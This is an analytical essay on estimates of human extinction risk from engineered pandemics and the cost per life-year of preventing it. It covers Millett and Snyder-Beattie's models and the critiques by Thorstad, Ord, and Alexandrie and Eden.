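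Clare's point about technology is especially strong for biology. None of the conflicts in Grilo's data involved an engineered pathogen that could spread around the world, so the rarity of very deadly years among them is weak evidence about the risk from such a weapon. The same objection applies to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power laws, because data on past attacks and wars cannot establish that the yearly risk is one in a million or that it is one in a trillion.

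### Whether uncertainty should raise the estimate

Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but argue that this "is not cause for reassurance". Uncertainty about a very low estimate usually makes the overall risk higher.

Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million a year, but there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong. If the true risk in that case is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. If it is zero, the overall risk is 0.9 in a million. Allowing for error therefore raises the estimate about elevenfold in the first case but lowers it by only a tenth in the second.

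This is a good argument against treating an unknown risk as negligible, but it requires some reason to think the higher value has a real chance of being true. The elevenfold increase in the example depends on the assumed 10% chance, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 would leave the estimate almost unchanged. The argument also has much less effect on high estimates. If there is an even chance that the survey's 2% is thousands of times too high, the overall risk falls to about 1%.

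Grilo's results show how easily the method can go wrong. The median risk across his fitted distributions was zero, but the mean was 0.6% a year because a few fits gave enormous values. At that rate, humanity would have had only about a 3% chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. The mean is the right figure for a decision based on expected value, but only if implausible models receive little weight.

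Millett and Snyder-Beattie's historical models may understate the risk, because they leave out what the two regard as the main future danger, technology that makes advanced biological weapons much easier to build. Lewis agrees, and adds that the models do not cover every route to extinction. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie also list developments that could cut the risk by many orders of magnitude, including better vaccines and surveillance. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* that the general difficulty is that anything that could cause extinction has been either very improbable in the past or entirely unprecedented. This uncertainty means the risk could be higher than the models suggest, but it does not justify a specific higher estimate.

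### Later estimates

Ord later put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, a category broader than extinction, at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. The 1 in 30 estimate is close to the survey's 2%, but about 170 times the combined risk from terrorism and war in the power-law model. Thorstad objects that such a high estimate needs a detailed argument, and that Ord relies mostly on facts that sceptics also accept. He also finds little credible support for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much lower figures.

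In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also covered the period to 2100, the specialists' and general forecasters' estimates differed by a factor of 100. Both groups gave judgements, as the 2008 respondents had, so their estimates do not provide the missing evidence about how a pandemic would lead to extinction.

Much of the recent concern about artificial intelligence is about smaller attacks. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI could give people who want to kill on a large scale an easy way to kill millions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the evidence for such warnings as limited, since no AI-enabled attack of this kind has happened, and reports that informed people disagree about how worried to be. In the power-law model, AI would matter most if it made attacks more severe. Doubling the number of attacks would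 double the extinction risk, but lowering the exponent from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes a larger share of attacks severe, would raise it about ninefold.

The table gives the 2017 paper's figures as published, with yearly risks multiplied by 100, beside the later estimates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemic | Extinction | To 2100 | 2% |
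| 2008 survey, natural pandemic | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.05% |
| Laboratory model | Extinction or permanent collapse after a research accident or misuse | A century | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | Extinction after an attack kills over 5 billion | A century | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | Extinction after biological warfare kills over 5 billion | A century | 0.005% |
| Ord, engineered pandemics | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 3.3% |
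| Ord, natural pandemics | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | 0.01% |
| Tournament, specialists | Existential risk from biology | To 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament, general forecasters | Existential risk from biology | To 2100 | 0.01% |

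## The argument that preventing extinction is a cheap way to save life-years

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used their estimates of extinction risk to calculate the cost of saving a year of life. They imagined a single programme of better health care, estimated how many years of life it would save by preventing biological attacks of each size, and divided its cost by that number. Preventing extinction would cost between 12 cents and $1,600 per life-year, and preventing ordinary attacks at least $250,000. The gap is so wide because the calculation counts everyone who might live over the next million years. Critics dispute how many such people there will be, and how much of their future a programme in this century can protect.

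### The formula and its inputs

The cost per life-year is C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost of the programme, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the life-years lost in each event, and R is the share of the risk the programme removes.

The cost figure is based on a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would take $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended this to a century, allowing for cheaper maintenance and occasional upgrades, and arrived at a total of $250 billion, or an average of $2.5 billion a year.

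For ordinary attacks, N comes from the historical frequencies, and each death counts as 50 lost life-years. For extinction, N is the chance per century given by each of their three estimates. They assume that humanity would otherwise continue at 10 billion people for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That makes 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, which they round down to 10^16 in the results.

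The World Bank expected the programme to prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume it would also cut deaths from biological attacks by 20%. Their deliberately cautious guess is that it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because an attacker would probably design an extinction-level pathogen to defeat medical treatment.

With the survey's 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic, the programme saves 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^12 life-years in expectation. Dividing $250 billion by this gives $0.125 per life-year. The other results follow in the same way:

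| Threat | N, per century | Loss per event | R | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 1–10 deaths | 20% | $25 million–$250 million |
| Event | 10 | 100–1,000 deaths | 20% | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 deaths | 20% | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, survey (Model 1) | 0.0005–0.02 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, laboratory research (Model 2) | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
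| Extinction, power laws (Model 3) | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $18–$50 |

The $250 billion is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Large errors in the 1% wouldn't change the ranking either. Even on the least favourable estimate, R for extinction would have to fall to about 0.006% before preventing extinction cost as much as the cheapest disaster prevention. Comparisons with other health spending are less secure because they depend on both the $250 billion and the 1%.

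### Natural pandemics

The table leaves out natural pandemics, which the programme was originally meant to prevent. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year, the low end of the Center for Global Development's estimate, of a pandemic that kills fifteen million people, as COVID-19 did in two years. That is 300,000 expected deaths a year. Preventing a fifth of them would save 60,000 lives for $2.5 billion, or about $42,000 per life. If each victim lost ten years, the cost would be about $4,200 per life-year. If each lost the 50 years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume for attacks, it would be about $830.

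On these figures, the benefit from preventing natural pandemics is enough to justify the programme by the standards of rich countries, which typically accept anything below $100,000 per life-year. Any reduction in extinction risk comes at no extra cost. However, the figures also show that the published comparison is with relatively expensive ways of saving life-years. Preventing extinction is still cheaper than preventing natural pandemics on most of the estimates, but the difference in cost is much smaller than it is with ordinary attacks, and it may disappear at the top of Model 2's range.

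### Counting mainly the near future

Governments answer mostly to people alive now, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with a discount rate, the percentage by which the value of future benefits and costs falls with each year of delay. At 5%, one life-year every year forever is worth 20 life-years today, so a future with 10 billion people alive each year counts as 200 billion life-years instead of 10^16. At 1%, it counts as a trillion.

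| Estimate of extinction risk | Cost per life-year at 1% | Cost per life-year at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Survey (Model 1) | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory research (Model 2) | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
| Power laws (Model 3) | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Only the survey's estimates meet the $100,000 threshold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that ordinary health care is better value under the other two models, though they still prefer preventing extinction to preventing small attacks.

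The discounted costs are probably too low. They match, to within about 5%, the result of spreading the $250 billion evenly over the century, discounting it, and dividing by the benefit of removing 1% of the whole century's risk today. That calculation discounts spending in year 80 but not the benefit of preventing a catastrophe in year 80, and it should discount both. Spreading the risk evenly over the century as well makes the costs about five times higher at a 5% discount rate and 1.6 times higher at 1%. At 5%, the survey's range becomes roughly $6,000 to $250,000, which still passes easily with its 2% estimate for engineered pandemics but fails with its 0.05% estimate for natural ones.

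Another way to leave out future generations is to count only people already alive, as Lewis (2018) did in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He multiplied the 7.6 billion people then living by the average of 32.5 years each had left, which gives 247 billion life-years. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century and, citing the 2017 paper, a project that costs $1 billion a year and cuts that risk by a hundredth. He estimated that the project would save about 330,000 life-years a year in expectation, at about $3,000 each. The 2017 paper's own programme costs $2.5 billion a year for the same cut, which raises the figure to about $7,600 per life-year. That is still good value for a rich country, but it depends on the 1% risk, which is far higher than the estimates from the two models based on laboratory research and past attacks.

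Others have reused the assumption that $250 billion buys a 1% cut in risk. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* combines it with Ord's estimate of a roughly 3% risk from biology, and puts the cost of preventing biological catastrophe at $1,000 per present life saved, compared with $4,500 for global health charities. The assumption and Ord's estimate alone would give about $100,000 per life, so the $1,000 figure must depend on spending about a hundred times as effective as the health programme.

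The case for some spending does not depend on counting benefits to future generations. The researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Alexandrie and Eden (2023) cite in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that many measures against global catastrophe are likely to pass the cost-benefit tests that governments already use. Those tests support spending only until the cost of doing more exceeds the benefit to present people. The spending they justify may be far less than the undiscounted figures would support.

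### Other risks to humanity

A programme that prevents extinction by disease does not save a million years of human life if something else ends humanity a few centuries later. Thorstad (2023) makes this objection in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He uses r for the chance per century that humanity ends from any cause, and b for the part of that chance that comes from biology.

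If the risk of extinction per century, r, stays constant, humanity survives i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i. With 10^12 life-years in each century, the expected number of future life-years is 10^12 × (1 − r)/r. At r = 20% this is 4 × 10^12, which is 2,500 times smaller than the paper's figure of 10^16.

Thorstad considers two programmes. The first cuts biological risk by 1% in every future century and adds about 10^10 × b/r² life-years. Its cost per life-year is about 10^4 × r² times the original figure, or 400 times at r = 20%. The second cuts biological risk only in the present century and adds 10^10 × b/r life-years. Its cost per life-year is 10^4 × r times the original figure, or 2,000 times at r = 20%.

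Thorstad reads the paper as describing the first programme, but the second fits better because Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their $250 billion buys one century of protection. The second also damages their argument more. The table applies Thorstad's formulas to the 2017 figures. His working paper gives the survey's lower estimate as 0.005 instead of 0.0005, so its highest costs for that model at r = 20% are $200 and $1,000 when they should be $2,000 and $10,000.

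| Model | Original | r = 20%, cut in every century | r = 20%, cut in this century only | r = 1%, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey (Model 1) | $0.125–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $250–$10,000 | $25–$500 |
| Laboratory research (Model 2) | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $62,500–$3.1 million | $3,100–$156,000 |
| Power laws (Model 3) | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $36,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

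(In the last column, the survey's upper estimate is capped at 1%, because biological risk cannot exceed total risk.)

Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health charities, which save a life for several thousand dollars, or about $100 per life-year. A one-century programme costs less than that per life-year only under the survey's higher estimates and a low background risk. At r = 20%, Model 2's cost estimates also overlap with those for preventing disasters, so preventing extinction is no longer at least a hundred times cheaper on every estimate.

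For the one-century programme, the cost simplifies to $25 × r/b, so it depends only on biology's share of the total risk. If biology accounts for a tenth of the total, a life-year costs $250 whether the total is 20% or 2%. Some of the table's combinations imply a more plausible share than others. The people surveyed in 2008 put the total risk at 19% and the risk from engineered pandemics at 2%, which gives about $240. Someone who combines a total of 20% with Model 2 must think that biology contributes less than a thousandth of the risk. Someone worried mainly about AI might hold that view, but few people who trust the cautious historical method for biology would put the total so high.

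Thorstad concludes from the formula that surviving any one century is less valuable if extinction risk is high and never falls. The conclusion is surprising, since people often argue that extinction risk deserves attention because it is very high. Thorstad posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord agreed and said that he had made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*.

But Ord rejected the charge of a mistake. He thought it reasonable to give humanity the lifespan of a typical species, and more contentious to assume that risk would stay high permanently. He also argued that uncertainty favours assuming a longer future. The nautilus has existed for about 500 million years. If humanity had even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long, that alone would add 1.25 million years to its expected future, more than the million years that 10^16 life-years represent.

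His arithmetic is right, and it shows that the argument needs only a little confidence in a safe future. At r = 20%, surviving this century is worth 5 × 10^12 life-years. A 1 in 2,000 chance that humanity then becomes safe for a million years would add another 5 × 10^12. But the lifespans of other species are poor evidence for that chance, because none of those species could build a weapon that would wipe itself out. Millett and Snyder-Beattie propose that most catastrophic biological risk comes from human agency, which is hard to reconcile with using *Homo erectus* to predict how long humanity will last. Their figure for L can be right only if people bring the new dangers under control and keep them there for thousands of centuries.

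Thorstad also points out a technical problem with multiplying separate averages for N and L. The two are strongly linked, since a riskier future contains fewer people. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with a 2% biological risk and 10^13 life-years, and the other with a 0.02% risk and 10^16 life-years. Multiplying the average risk by the average number of life-years gives an expected loss about 46 times larger than calculating the expected loss in each future and then averaging. Ord found this objection more interesting than the three in the paper's title and wished that Thorstad had developed it.

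### How many people there will be

The figure of 10^16 life-years also depends on the population staying at 10 billion. Thorstad objects that most demographers expect the population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then decline. Women worldwide have about 2.3 children each, down from more than five in 1965, and many countries are well below the two or so needed to keep a population stable. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projections he cites, calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Even if they all lived to 100, that would be at most 3 × 10^12 life-years, about 3,000 times fewer than 10^16.

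This reduction and the one for background risk cannot be multiplied together. If most future people are born in the next few centuries, a disaster thousands of years from now would eliminate few life-years, so background risk lowers the total much less.

Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that their birth rates are falling too, and that their children do not reliably share their preferences. Ord replies that the number of people the Earth can support is still a better guide than extending today's trends for millions of years, and that adding some scenarios of permanent decline would barely change the expected total. He is probably right about the expected total, since even a 1% chance of a lasting population of 10 billion would add 10^14 life-years, over thirty times the total in the low-fertility projection. But then nearly all the expected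 value comes from an unlikely future. Ord suggests that critics should instead ask whether people should use expected value to make decisions in such cases.

### Whether extinction is a special case

The cost comparison moves directly from disasters to extinction. This is reasonable if humanity would recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, because then only extinction would destroy the long future. The economists Alexandrie and Eden question whether humanity would recover. They accept that future lives matter as much as present ones, and ask what standard theories of family size predict after a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

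In the theory associated with Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe, survivors have more land each, grow richer and have more children until the population is back at its limit. In a second theory, social norms determine family size, so survivors have no more children than before, and a population cut in half stays at half of what it would have been. In a third, the Barro-Becker model, scarce workers also earn higher wages, so they give up more income when they spend time raising children. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of this model, catastrophes that kill more than about 13% of people reduce the long-run population by a larger share than they kill.

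They also describe a war that kills half the population and destroys half of all buildings and machines. Wages and wealth per person stay the same, so under economic theories survivors have no reason to have larger families, and the loss is permanent. A pandemic leaves buildings and machines intact, so its long-run effect depends much more on which theory is right.

Besides a 2% chance of extinction, the medians in the 2008 survey imply an 8% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people but leaves survivors. If such a pandemic permanently reduced the population by 15%, roughly a billion people at the time, the expected loss would be 1.2% of humanity's future, compared with 2% from extinction. Better health systems would probably reduce the expected loss from these pandemics by more than the 1% reduction assumed for extinction risk, so most of the programme's long-run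 benefit could come from protection against pandemics with survivors, which the paper leaves out.

To show that other spending can compete with preventing extinction, Alexandrie and Eden consider a programme that spends $5,000 to save a life with bed nets and adds $40,000 of capital so that wealth per person does not fall. If the resulting population increase were permanent, each $100 would create about a thousand times as many future lives as the same amount spent on biosecurity, according to a published estimate for biosecurity. They warn against taking this literally, since it requires one theory of family size to hold indefinitely. The result is more useful as a warning about the method, because almost anything assumed to have a permanent effect looks very cheap when a calculation includes all the lives in an enormous future.

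Their general framework also assumes that governments already spend money on each risk in the way that best serves people alive today. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think governments have neglected the most extreme risks. If they are right, there may be unusually cheap ways to reduce extinction risk that the framework rules out by assumption.

### What the authors would buy

Millett and Snyder-Beattie do not recommend spending the $250 billion based on their estimates alone. They want more research first, including studies of species that disease has wiped out, because better information would cost little compared with a large programme that might be a mistake.

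Millett and Snyder-Beattie favour contingency plans for the worst case. Countries know how to move to a war economy, but have no clear way to turn a large share of their output towards fighting a disease. They suggest small trials, such as paying people or companies who keep essential services running for a year without catching influenza. They also prefer tests and treatments that work against many diseases over those made for one, since an attacker might use several pathogens or an unfamiliar one. Examples include vaccine templates that scientists can adapt quickly and genetic sequencing that detects a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms.

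Their remaining priority is to prevent arms races, partly by strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, whose review conference nearly collapsed in December 2016. Giving the convention's small office the $77 million a year that the equivalent office for chemical weapons receives would cost about 3% as much as the health programme. To reduce extinction risk as much per dollar as that programme, the larger office would need to lower the risk by only about 0.03%. Nobody has measured whether it would, but the 1% reduction attributed to the health programme is also an assumption.
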